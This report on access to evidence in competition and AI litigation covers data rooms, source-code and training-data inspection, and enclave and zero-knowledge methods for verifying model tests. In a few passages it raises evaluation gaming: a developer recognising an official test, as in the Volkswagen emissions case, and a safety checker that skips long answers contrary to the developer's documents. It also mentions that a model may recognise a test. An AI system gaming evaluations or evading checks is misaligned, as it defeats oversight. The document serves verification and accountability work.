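The Competition Commission gave the three groups 14 days from the judgment to respond to its findings. A week after the judgment, BMI filed a second case, which the Competition Appeal Tribunal put on hold. In November the tribunal formally allowed the three groups' applications.

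In 2014 the CMA decided that HCA should sell hospitals in London. HCA appealed, and its economists found errors in the price analysis that the advisers had demanded to test in 2013. The CMA accepted that it had to reconsider, and in 2016 it dropped the requirement to sell.

The CMA discussed its data rooms and confidentiality rings with outside advisers in 2016. According to the CMA's summary, the advisers asked for clear rules and a predictable process, and thought that a company's own lawyers or staff should sometimes have access. The CMA then published templates for the undertakings and rules so that advisers would know what to expect (Wired-GOV, *CMA looks to help companies with disclosure process*).

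### Complaints about short periods and physical rooms

EU data rooms have had similar problems. In April 2026 Laila Medina, an Advocate General who gives independent opinions to the Court of Justice, concluded that the European Commission had breached the defence rights of Bulgarian Energy Holding, a state-owned company. Medina supported data rooms in principle but criticised how the Commission had run the one in this case, according to Hirst (2026), in *BEH’s defense rights were breached by antitrust data-room process*. Her opinion does not bind the Court.

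Law firms have also complained in the Commission's consultation on its antitrust procedure, which began in July 2025. One firm's response, summarised on LexBlog, asks the Commission to give outside advisers the entire file in confidence, without a time limit or a requirement to view it in a physical room. *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026), the law firm Noerr's account of feedback from 73 companies, firms and associations, says growing volumes of data make access slower and more expensive. It suggests the reform could follow the Digital Markets Act, as the AI regulation does, although the AI rules still allow access to be restricted to short periods and physical rooms.

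Authorities have some good reasons for short, supervised access. The Commission's guide cites the risk of leaks, the staff a room needs and the legal deadlines in merger cases. The Competition Commission's guidance told officials to use rooms sparingly because of the cost, and to resist early requests made before it was clear which information mattered. The argument about deadlines is weak in AI cases, which can run for years. Supervision would cost money, but a few more weeks of it would cost little compared with losing a case in court.

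A supervised data room can be virtual. In 2020 the EU's General Court required the Commission to review potentially sensitive Facebook documents only in a virtual data room, with Facebook's lawyers present (Noerr, *European Court proposes ad-hoc virtual data room in Facebook case*, 2020). This room limited the authority's access to protect the company's documents. IEU Monitoring's *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023) reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that the arrangement did not protect personal data well enough, and that the court rejected the complaint in 2023.

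The CMA's *Draft confidentiality ring undertakings* offer a compromise between a confidentiality ring and a data room. The advisers use password-protected computers that have restricted storage and may connect to one another. An adviser who breaks the undertakings may also lose access to later CMA rings and rooms. No software can stop an unsupervised remote reader from photographing the screen. That risk may be acceptable for a rival's test scores, but probably not for a working method of disabling a model's safeguards.

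### Signs that a room is failing

A company should object while the data room is still open. The tribunal in *BMI* thought the hospital groups might have done better to sue even earlier.

The easiest problem to spot is a data room that is open for too few days. The AI regulation guarantees 21 days for an answer, about 15 of them working days, and by the tribunal's rule of thumb the room should be open on every working day. The amount of data matters too. If the advisers spend most of their time reproducing the authority's main result, they will have little left to test it, and they should ask for an extension as soon as they notice.

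Missing code is just as serious, because with the tables alone the advisers can check the arithmetic but not how the authority cleaned the data or which records it dropped. The *BMI* tribunal relied on a 2008 case about NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service. NICE had disclosed a great deal, including a read-only copy of its economic model, but the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required a version the other side could run. In a dispute over an AI model's test scores, the equivalent would be disclosing the scoring software and the model's unscored answers.

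Another sign is that officials give no reasons when they refuse to clear a result. They should identify the figure, explain what someone could work out from it and say whether a rounded number or a percentage would be acceptable. In the cement example, an official who struck out the 3 percent along with the €3 would have destroyed the defence without keeping anything more secret. An AI case has no hearing officer to settle such a dispute, so the advisers should also put the refused result in a confidential version of their report, where a court could find it later.

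A data room is useless if no suitable expert can attend. The terms may admit only lawyers, the expert may be unavailable on the set dates, or the ban on the expert's later work may be too broad. The hospital groups could use other advisers for price negotiations, but few machine-learning specialists could accept a similar ban on advising developers. If every qualified candidate refuses a three-year ban, the authority should shorten it or limit it to the rival whose data are in the room.

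## Inspecting source code, training data and weights

A data room works when the evidence fits on an office computer and an expert can test it with ordinary statistical software. Much of the technical evidence in an AI case meets neither condition. The expert may have to run a program to find its faults, a training collection may be too large to copy, and a model cannot run without specialised machines. Competition authorities have little experience with such evidence, but courts have more, from criminal trials that relied on secret software and from copyright lawsuits against AI developers.

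### DNA software

Laboratories use a program called TrueAllele when a sample, such as a swab from a gun, contains DNA from several people. It estimates how much more likely the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. Its developer, Cybergenetics, keeps the source code secret, and defendants have often asked to see it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found 24 proceedings in which the two sides disputed access to the code. The court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

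In *People v Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a Californian appeal court refused to order disclosure of the source code for TrueAllele, Mark Perlin's DNA analysis program. It reasoned that the defence expert already understood the method, which Perlin's patents and articles described, and could judge its reliability from published studies. Most of that evidence came from Perlin, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

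In 2021 a New Jersey appeal court reached the opposite result in *State v Pickett*. Perlin, the software's developer, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies before the court, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The judges did not accept that a developer's own studies could justify refusing an independent check of them, and they gave the defence access to the source code under a protective order.

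The defence in *Pickett* could also point to a fault that inspection had already found in a similar program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), developed by New York City's medical examiner. In 2016 a federal judge ordered disclosure of its code. When some of the places on the genome that the program was supposed to compare provided little information, the code left them out. The published method did not mention this, and later work showed that the omission could overstate the evidence of guilt.

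These programs calculate a ratio for each place on the genome and multiply the ratios together. Suppose the ratios at three places are 20, 10 and 0.5, where the 0.5 slightly favours the suspect. The product is 100. A program that drops the third place gives 200, which makes the evidence against the suspect look twice as strong.

A description of the method would never have exposed this. Similarly, a developer might state in its documents that a second model checks every answer for safety, while the code skips answers above a certain length to save time. An authority that relied on the documents would not learn about the skipped answers, and neither would a rival's lawyer who read them in a confidentiality ring.

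Pickett's lawyers could show why they needed the code only because another court had opened a comparable program to inspection. Cen and colleagues call this problem a "Catch-22" because a party needs inside information to justify its request for inside information. They also observe that when courts compelled disclosure, it often exposed clear flaws and the cases settled.

A program's size is a weaker objection to inspecting its source code than it seems, because an expert doesn't have to read all of it. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, which would take an expert 17,000 hours, or more than eight working years, to read at ten lines an hour. The expert can instead run the program on samples whose contributors are known, find the results that look wrong and read the parts of the code that produced them. That requires a copy that runs, as the NICE case on the medicines model already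 suggested.

### State v Loomis

In *State v Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted much less. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. Loomis could not see how it calculated the score. The court held that his sentence still satisfied due process, because he could check the score and the facts that went into it, and because earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate. But it required every score to come with a written warning telling judges, among other things, that the method is secret and that the score rests on data about groups.

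Loomis could therefore have corrected a wrong number of past arrests, but he could not find out how much each arrest counted or whether the program had rated him or mostly the group he resembled. The Houston judge who refused to dismiss the teachers' claim a year later thought that lacking this kind of information could itself breach due process. The cases differ partly because the Wisconsin judges treated the score as only one factor among several.

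The Canadian government made a similar argument in *Mehrara v Canada* (2024), a case about software that displays visa applications to immigration officers. It described the software as a display tool and the officer as the person who decides. The court did not order disclosure of the officers' working notes or of an automated risk indicator, and the department deleted its spreadsheets every day. An AI authority that used a model to sort through a million log entries might also say that its officials had made all the decisions, but the defence would still want to know which entries the model had set aside.

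A company facing an EU fine is in a better position than Loomis was, because the UPS judgment requires the authority to disclose its own model as well as the inputs. The American cases are mainly a warning about software owned by someone else, such as a private testing firm or a rival.

### Searching training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers filed similar cases. The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, and individual authors had already sued over books. All these plaintiffs had to find their own works in training datasets that only the developers could open.

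At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the collections efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a closely controlled room in San Francisco with laptops connected to the data, and the court agreed. Authors in a related Californian case, which later joined the New York cases, accepted similar terms that month. Their inspectors signed a visitors' log, used a computer without internet access and could not bring in recording devices.

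The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) approved Microsoft's detailed rules of March 2025 for such an inspection. The rules covered only post-training data, the examples that developers use to refine a model after its main training. Outside lawyers and experts could inspect the data if they had signed the non-disclosure agreement and Microsoft had received their names five business days ahead. The rules avoid several of the faults that led the tribunal to reject the Competition Commission's data room in the BMI case.

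| Subject | BMI data room, 2013 | Microsoft inspection, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two working days | Every business day, and searches may run overnight by arrangement |
| Private discussion | No separate room | An unmonitored room nearby, with internet access |
| Supervision | Officials in charge of the room | Visual monitoring from outside the room, only to prevent copying |
| Advisers' own software | None beyond the laptops provided | Licensed tools, on seven days' notice |
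| Notes | 20 pages about the client's own data and derived or public information | Counts, match scores and file names, but no copied training data |
| Evidence to use in court | Officials black out the notes | Limited extracts on request. Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object, and the court can decide |

The rules let experts write down match scores and file names, so the experts can leave each day with the results they came for, without waiting for the official check that EU data rooms require. Their notes also stay protected from the other side.

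OpenAI's sandbox, two virtual machines (simulated computers) running on its own servers, ran less smoothly. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions*, the publishers' lawyers, Lieberman, Maisel, Parker and colleagues (2026), count nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and accuse OpenAI of refusing to install some software and stopping searches that were still running. In November 2024, after the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, one machine lost their programs and results. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI replies that the Times had asked for a change to the machine and had wrongly saved its searches on a temporary drive. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and the Times only had to run the searches again.

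Whichever side was at fault, the work was by both accounts stored without a backup on a machine its owner could reconfigure. A nightly copy held by an independent person would have limited the loss to a day's work. In a case with a 21-day deadline, losing 150 hours of work could end the defence's analysis.

The parties then spent months agreeing on searches that OpenAI would run itself. According to Cen and colleagues, they settled on two methods. One looks for web addresses such as the Times' own, and the other looks for exact matches to six-word sequences from each article. The first can miss articles republished on other sites, and the second can miss paraphrases that change every sixth word. The second can also return false matches, because a common phrase matches thousands of pages unrelated to the Times. Anyone who relies on such a search should therefore disclose the sequences, the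 rule for counting a match and a sample of the matches.

The searches produced usable evidence. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million articles, and their experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of them in training, according to PPC Land's report on OpenAI's brief. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence of copying for the other 4.5 million.

### Who should run the search

The publishers now say that most of this effort was unnecessary. OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, testified for a second time in April 2026. According to Lieberman and colleagues, he revealed that the company had tools to search its training data for Times articles and had run such searches before. It had built the tools in an internal project called Giraffe. The lawyers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences that would have been avoided if OpenAI had been open.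 In July they asked the court to punish OpenAI.

OpenAI answered in August that the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on providing evidence. The public version of the motion blacks out much of Monaco's testimony, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the earlier searches matched the publishers' requests. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

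An AI authority could avoid much of this argument. In its first information request, it could ask the company which search tools it has, what it has already searched for and what it found, with a fine for false answers. It could then have the company run the search in front of an independent expert, who would choose some test passages to see whether the tool finds them.

### Other copyright cases

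In *Kadrey v Meta*, authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta withheld its data mix for competitive reasons. The court limited the authors to the data Meta had actually used, because the raw collection was much larger. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without consent. According to Contreras (2026), a trial on other issues was still to come in July 2026.

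Where a developer obtained its data can matter more than what is in it. In *Bartz v Anthropic* the judge held that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled. Emails and download records can prove piracy without searching the training set, and a developer can disclose these ordinary documents within a confidentiality ring.

Inspection also requires that the data still exist. In the Authors Guild litigation, the authors suing OpenAI accuse it of destroying data related to books. In September 2026, they asked the court in the *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) to rule on part of their case without a trial.

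Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. It dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. Inspecting the images would not have shown where the computers were. An authority will sometimes have the same difficulty proving where a model was trained, and invoices from a cloud company may settle the question faster than inspecting the model.

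### User logs

The publishers first asked for ChatGPT's user logs in May and June 2024, to find out how often it repeats their articles. OpenAI supplied a usable version on 22 January 2026, about twenty months later and a week before the deadline for collecting evidence.

The disputes over logs began with whether OpenAI had to keep them. In *Order* (Wang, 2025), the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence told OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve conversations it would otherwise delete, including those users had erased. OpenAI opposed the order as an invasion of privacy. In October, the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to preserve new conversations.

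The publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, which was 0.5 percent of its logs according to the National Law Review. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused and ordered it to produce the whole sample, because conversations that copy nothing also bear on fair use by showing what people use ChatGPT for. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He considered users' privacy interests weaker than in a wiretap case, since people had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

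OpenAI used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions in its first delivery, in December 2025, more than a thousand for each conversation. Wang called the data unusable, and OpenAI then produced a version with fewer redactions. In March 2026 she also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

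OpenAI's expert found that 24 of the 20 million conversations repeated an article word for word, a rate of 0.00012 percent. PPC Land reports that the experts for the Times and the Daily News group found almost the same rate, 0.00011 percent. The rate is low, but because the 20 million conversations were a 0.5 percent sample, 24 cases imply about 4,800 in the full set. Allowing for chance, the true number might be anywhere between 3,000 and 7,000.

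The estimate holds only if the sample resembles the whole. OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the chosen conversations, half of them because it had since deleted the originals and most of the rest because of a processing error. According to the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), Wang had raised the possibility that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete the evidence. If the million deleted conversations had repeated articles ten times as often as the rest, they would have added about 12 cases to the 24. An expert cannot test this, because the conversations are gone. Any authority that samples a company's logs after the company's normal deletion period has the same problem.

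Sampling has become a common way to resolve disputes over logs. In *Concord v Anthropic*, music publishers who accused Anthropic of copying song lyrics received a sample of five million conversations. According to OpenAI's page, both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce these conversations.

Only the publishers' lawyers and expert analysts may see the OpenAI logs, once identifying details have been removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. This is a confidentiality ring with extra technical controls, and it shows that a tool familiar from competition cases can work for logs. The delay came mostly from arguments about how many logs to provide and how heavily to redact them.

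Both sides have asked Stein to rule without a trial. He had not done so by 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Weights

No widely known court order has required a developer to give an opponent the weights of a closed commercial model. One may exist, since the parties to these lawsuits file many documents under seal. But a lawyer seeking such an order would have no familiar precedent to cite.

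When developers publish their weights, nobody needs a court order to inspect them. Anyone can download Llama, for example. The experts in *Kadrey* tried hard to make it repeat the authors' books, but it never produced more than about 50 words from any of them. In the Getty case, the English judge held that the published weights of Stable Diffusion do not contain copies of the photographs, although she let Getty appeal on that point.

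Those experts would not have learned much from reading the weights. A model with a trillion weights is a list of a trillion numbers, which would take a person more than 31,000 years to read at one number a second. No number stands for a particular book or rule. Training adjusts all of them a little at a time, so what the model learned from one text is spread across many numbers and mixed with what it learned from others. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, point out that courts are used to comparing a copy with the original, and that weights give them no copy to compare. The source is even harder to trace when a new model learns from text that an older model wrote.

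Weights become useful when an expert can run them, because the expert can then remove the filters, repeat a test under different conditions and measure activity inside the model. Suppose the model in the earlier example of the 100 practice networks has a trillion weights of one byte each.

- The weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. A chip with 200 gigabytes of memory holds a fifth of that, so the expert needs at least five chips, and in practice more, because the model also has to store the session it is working on.
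- Ten attempts at each of 100 networks make 1,000 runs. If a run takes three hours, that is 3,000 hours of work.
- A server that handles 20 runs at once needs 150 hours, a little over six days without a fault.

That would use up more than a quarter of the 21 days the AI regulation guarantees, before anyone had analysed a result or tried a second set of conditions. Without the developer's serving software, the expert could also spend weeks getting the model to work.

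Even ordinary access to a model can cost more than a smaller party can afford. In 2024 the Times and OpenAI argued about how much the newspaper's expert could use the models. OpenAI offered $15,000 worth of use at its retail prices, with the two sharing the cost beyond that, and the Times said it needed about $800,000 worth. An author complaining about one book could not afford that, though a large developer could.

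In many disputes the weights are unnecessary. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, and they build a three-part test for judges on this idea. To find out whether a company sold the version it had tested, it is enough to compare the hashes of the two versions. To find out whether customers could get instructions for an attack, it is enough to examine the public interface and the logs. An expert needs to run the weights when the dispute is about how the model behaves without its filters, or about internal measurements, such as those used to support a claim that the model recognised a test.

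### Which tool for which evidence

The copyright cases add a third tool, hosted inspection, to confidentiality rings and data rooms. The evidence stays on its owner's machines, and the other side's expert runs searches or tests on it in person or over a secure connection.

| Evidence | Confidentiality ring | Data room | Hosted inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Experts read everything in their own offices. Cheap, with some risk of leaks | Experts read everything but take away only a checked report. Worth the cost for the few most dangerous documents | Adds nothing |
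| Source code | Experts read and run their own copy. A leak could give a competitor the whole program | Experts read the code, and run it if the room has the right software. Slow, but safer | Experts run it in its original setting. The owner may see what they look at |
| Training data | Only lists, samples and search results are small enough to share | The same, with tighter control over personal data | Experts search the whole collection. Takes weeks, and the owner controls the machines |
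| User logs | Experts analyse a sample without names. Some private details may remain | Experts analyse the same sample, and only totals leave | Experts search all the logs that still exist. Useful if they doubt the sample |
| Weights | Experts can run any test, if they can pay for the machines. Nobody can undo a leak | The authority must buy or rent servers, and it becomes a target for thieves | Experts run tests without getting a copy. The owner must supply machines and staff |

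The tools used in merger and cartel cases work for documents and log samples with few changes. Source code can be inspected in a data room if experts can run it there. American patent courts already handle code this way, usually on a computer without internet access from which lawyers may print only short extracts. Whole training collections and weights need hosted inspection, because the owner has the necessary machines and a stolen copy of the weights could not be recalled.

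Few accused companies will need to inspect their own model or data in this way, since they have both. If the Commission reported that it had found 40,000 unauthorised articles in a developer's training data, the developer could repeat the search on its own machines, as long as it received the list of articles and the matching code. But it could not inspect a rival's model that the Commission had used as a comparison. The AI regulation gives the defence's advisers access to the file, which would contain the results of a test on the rival's model but probably not the model itself. The regulation has no procedure for an inspection on the rival's premises.

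The Commission could fill this gap by having its own evaluator run the tests that the defence's expert proposes. The expert would write the instructions and see the rival's answers under the terms of disclosure, while the rival's weights would stay where they are. The rival would have to agree, or the Commission would need its own grounds for evaluating that model. If neither was possible, the safest course would be to drop the comparison, the choice Roth gave Google in *Infederation*.

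During a hosted inspection, the owner should not have sole control. The OpenAI dispute suggests fixing several terms in advance: the software on the machine, a nightly backup held by an independent person, a ban on the owner reading the expert's searches, and a written statement of the searches the owner has already made. The time allowed for inspection should run only while the machine is working. Secure enclaves, which can certify which program ran on a machine that someone else owns, could eventually provide some of the trust this requires.

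## Proving a test result without revealing the model

When an expert tests a model on its owner's machines, the weights stay safe but the owner can record the test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a problem of mutual privacy. A developer wants to hide its weights, design and training methods, and an evaluator wants to hide its questions and scoring rules. The evaluator also has to know which version it is testing, and the developer wants to be sure that the evaluator does only what they agreed.

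Some developers promise not to keep records of a test, but the evaluator cannot check this. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software recognised an official emissions test from details such as speed and steering wheel position. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system.

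A neutral person who sees both sides' secrets could solve the problem, and in a court case the judge might appoint an expert to do this. Cryptography and special hardware can reduce the need to trust that person. If the Commission had compared an accused company's model with a rival's, the company's expert could use these tools to get a score from the rival's model without getting its weights.

### Commitments

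A commitment ties the developer to a secret on a certain date without revealing it. The developer joins a long random number to its file of weights, computes a hash of the result and gives the hash to the authority. In a later dispute, an expert who receives the file and the random number can check that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, anyone who suspected that the secret was a particular document could hash their own copy and compare.

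The developer can hash each document in a training collection, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. If the collection holds a billion documents, the developer can later prove that it contains a particular document by showing that document and about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

In *zkLLMPoT*, a system by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. The authority should also commit to its questions, scoring program and number of attempts by hashing them before the test. It can then prove later that it did not drop the questions on which the model did well.

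A computer that reads one gigabyte a second needs about 17 minutes to compute an ordinary hash of a trillion weights of one byte each. The commitments that zero-knowledge proofs require take longer. Liang and colleagues report 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights for theirs on one graphics processor, which would mean about a day and a half for a trillion.

A commitment proves to anyone who holds it that the file is the original, but it does not show how the model behaves or whether that model is the one running.

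### One test in an enclave

A secure enclave can connect a commitment to a test result. The chip manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor and publishes certificates that authenticate them. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. It also uses its secret numbers to sign a report on the software it loaded.

Suppose the AI Office wants to know how many of 500 requests for help with cyberattacks a model refuses. The Office will not show the requests to the developer, and the developer will not hand over the weights. The test below follows the protocol in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), with commitments added at the start.

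1. The developer commits to its weights. The Office commits to its requests and scoring program.
2. The two sides agree on the software that will run the test. The software is open source, so each side can read it, build its own copy and work out the hash it should have.
3. One side starts the enclave on a rented machine. The processor hashes each layer of software as it loads. The enclave creates a public key, with which others can lock data, and a private key that never leaves it.
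4. The processor signs a report containing the software hashes, the public key and a random number that the person checking has just sent. The random number rules out an old report.
5. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the software hashes with its own. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
6. The developer sends its encrypted weights, and the Office sends its encrypted requests and scoring program. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
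7. The enclave checks both against the commitments, puts the requests to the model in an isolated area and scores the answers.
8. The processor signs a certificate, and the two sides enter it in a public log. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The certificate might look like this, with invented values.

| Entry | Value | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | a91f… | The hash that anyone gets by building the published software |
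| Weights | 3c07… | The developer's commitment |
| Requests and scoring program | e5d2… | The Office's commitment |
| Result | 455 refusals out of 500 | Nothing, since this is the new information |
| Signature | Made by the processor | The manufacturer's public certificate |

If the developer had substituted a safer model, the second entry would not match its commitment. If the Office had removed 50 requests that the model refused, the third would not match. A judge's expert could check this years later without seeing any of the weights or requests.

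Both sides still have to trust the chip manufacturer and whoever has physical control of the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's enclaves, adds that the signed report proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. The two sides should therefore read the software before they agree to it.

Physical control matters because someone who attaches a device to the machine can extract secrets from an enclave, as researchers showed in 2025. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports this attack. A developer that hosted the enclave might use it to read the requests, and anyone who obtained the signing secrets could forge a certificate. The safest place is a guarded data centre that belongs to neither side, though even that may not stop a hostile government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a substantial, though narrowing, gap between the commercial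 technology and what could withstand a state with access to the machine.

Early enclaves were slow because they ran on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on a graphics processor produced 202 tokens a second, at $0.12 per 100,000. The compressed version scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model. The researchers' protocol can certify that the compressed copy came from a particular original, but a company could still object that the copy behaves differently.

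Graphics processors now have enclaves too. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5 to 20.2 percent lower throughput on models of up to about 30 billion weights, a slowdown that matters little in a legal case. Larger models need several processors, and newer systems also encrypt the connections between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

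### The first live test with both sides blind

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported the first such test of a commercial developer's secret model with someone else's secret questions. Google put its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on a single graphics processor in its own cloud. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI tests, had never used on any model. AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute separately tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

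Both sides also wanted to hide some of their code, which makes it harder to know what the enclave will do. The system lets each side black out passages of its code, as long as the enclave confirms that they call only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can accept code it has not read.

Google could not fully comply because rewriting its model's code to use only open functions would have been too much work. AVERI accepted that some code remained uninspected. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's report, so AVERI was relying on a company that owned the model, hosted the machine and carried out part of the verification. That may be acceptable in a voluntary trial, but if Google were the accused company, an authority should insist on another host and check the report itself.

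Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. A company that first proposed an enclave test after receiving preliminary findings would probably spend much of its 21 days on them. The two sides could do this work while the Commission is still investigating.

The technique has grown quickly. In a 2024 trial with the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic, the model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the test had five questions. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still called for large efficiency gains before anyone could test leading models this way. The processor in Google's test has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 of them. Trask and colleagues say their next step is testing across many connected machines.

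### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't require trusting a chip manufacturer. Many of these proofs rely on the idea that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer multiplies a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To test the claim without repeating the multiplication, a checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3.

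- The second table times (2, 3) gives 5×2 + 6×3 = 28 and 7×2 + 8×3 = 38.
- The first table times (28, 38) gives 1×28 + 2×38 = 104 and 3×28 + 4×38 = 236.
- The claimed answer times (2, 3) gives 19×2 + 22×3 = 104 and 43×2 + 50×3 = 236.

The results agree. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239. A false answer passes only if the random numbers cancel the error, which almost never happens when the checker draws them from billions of possibilities. The check saves a lot of work on large tables. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables takes about a billion multiplications, and checking the result takes about three million.

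In this example the checker sees the tables. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to them first, then answers the random challenges in a disguised form and proves that the answers fit the commitment. A test result would go through these steps:

1. The developer commits to its weights, and both sides agree on the model's architecture and the scoring rule.
2. The auditor sends the questions.
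3. The developer runs the model and computes the proof.
4. The auditor, or anyone else with the proof, checks it without the weights.

The proof shows that the committed weights give this score on these questions. A court could check the proof again during an appeal. The parties still have to trust the mathematics and the checking software. The developer also sees the questions, an objection Bucknall and colleagues raised to the 2024 systems, so an authority using this method should assume that it can use each question only once.

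One of those systems, described in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), links a test score to a hash of the weights. It worked on models up to the size of a small language model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZkAudit that also covers training. The developer commits to its training data, proves that training on them produced the weights, and can then answer questions about the data with further proofs. Checking 1,020 flower pictures for similarity to a copyright holder's work cost $108. At that price per item, checking a billion items would cost more than $100 million. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and the image models it was tested on had only a few million weights.

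Proofs of single answers have improved much faster. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a committed model. That same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented another system and compared the two.

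| System | Size of model | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights? | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes | Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, added up from separate measurements | Yes | Liang and colleagues |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
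| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | Under four minutes for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | Yes | Solberg |

Proofs are slow partly because they have to account for every intermediate number in the calculation, and there are far more of these than weights. AI chips are also designed for short, approximate numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

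These costs are now low enough for a question-and-answer test. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving the answers to the 500 cyberattack requests would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one graphics processor. But Sable suits only models with public weights, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. FlashProve hides the weights, but each proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting covers a whole reply under a looser rule.

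Current proofs can't yet cover hacking tests with agents. Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, and an agent that works on a network for three hours can easily produce more text than that. Model size is another obstacle, since the largest models have more than a trillion weights. Anthropic itself calls FlashProve "intermediate progress", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

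Some methods need less computation because they prove only a sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied this to a model with 70 billion weights, in a single run. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took more than six minutes on a model with 7 billion weights. But each of the faster method's proofs reveals some of the weights, so a developer would probably refuse to send them to a rival.

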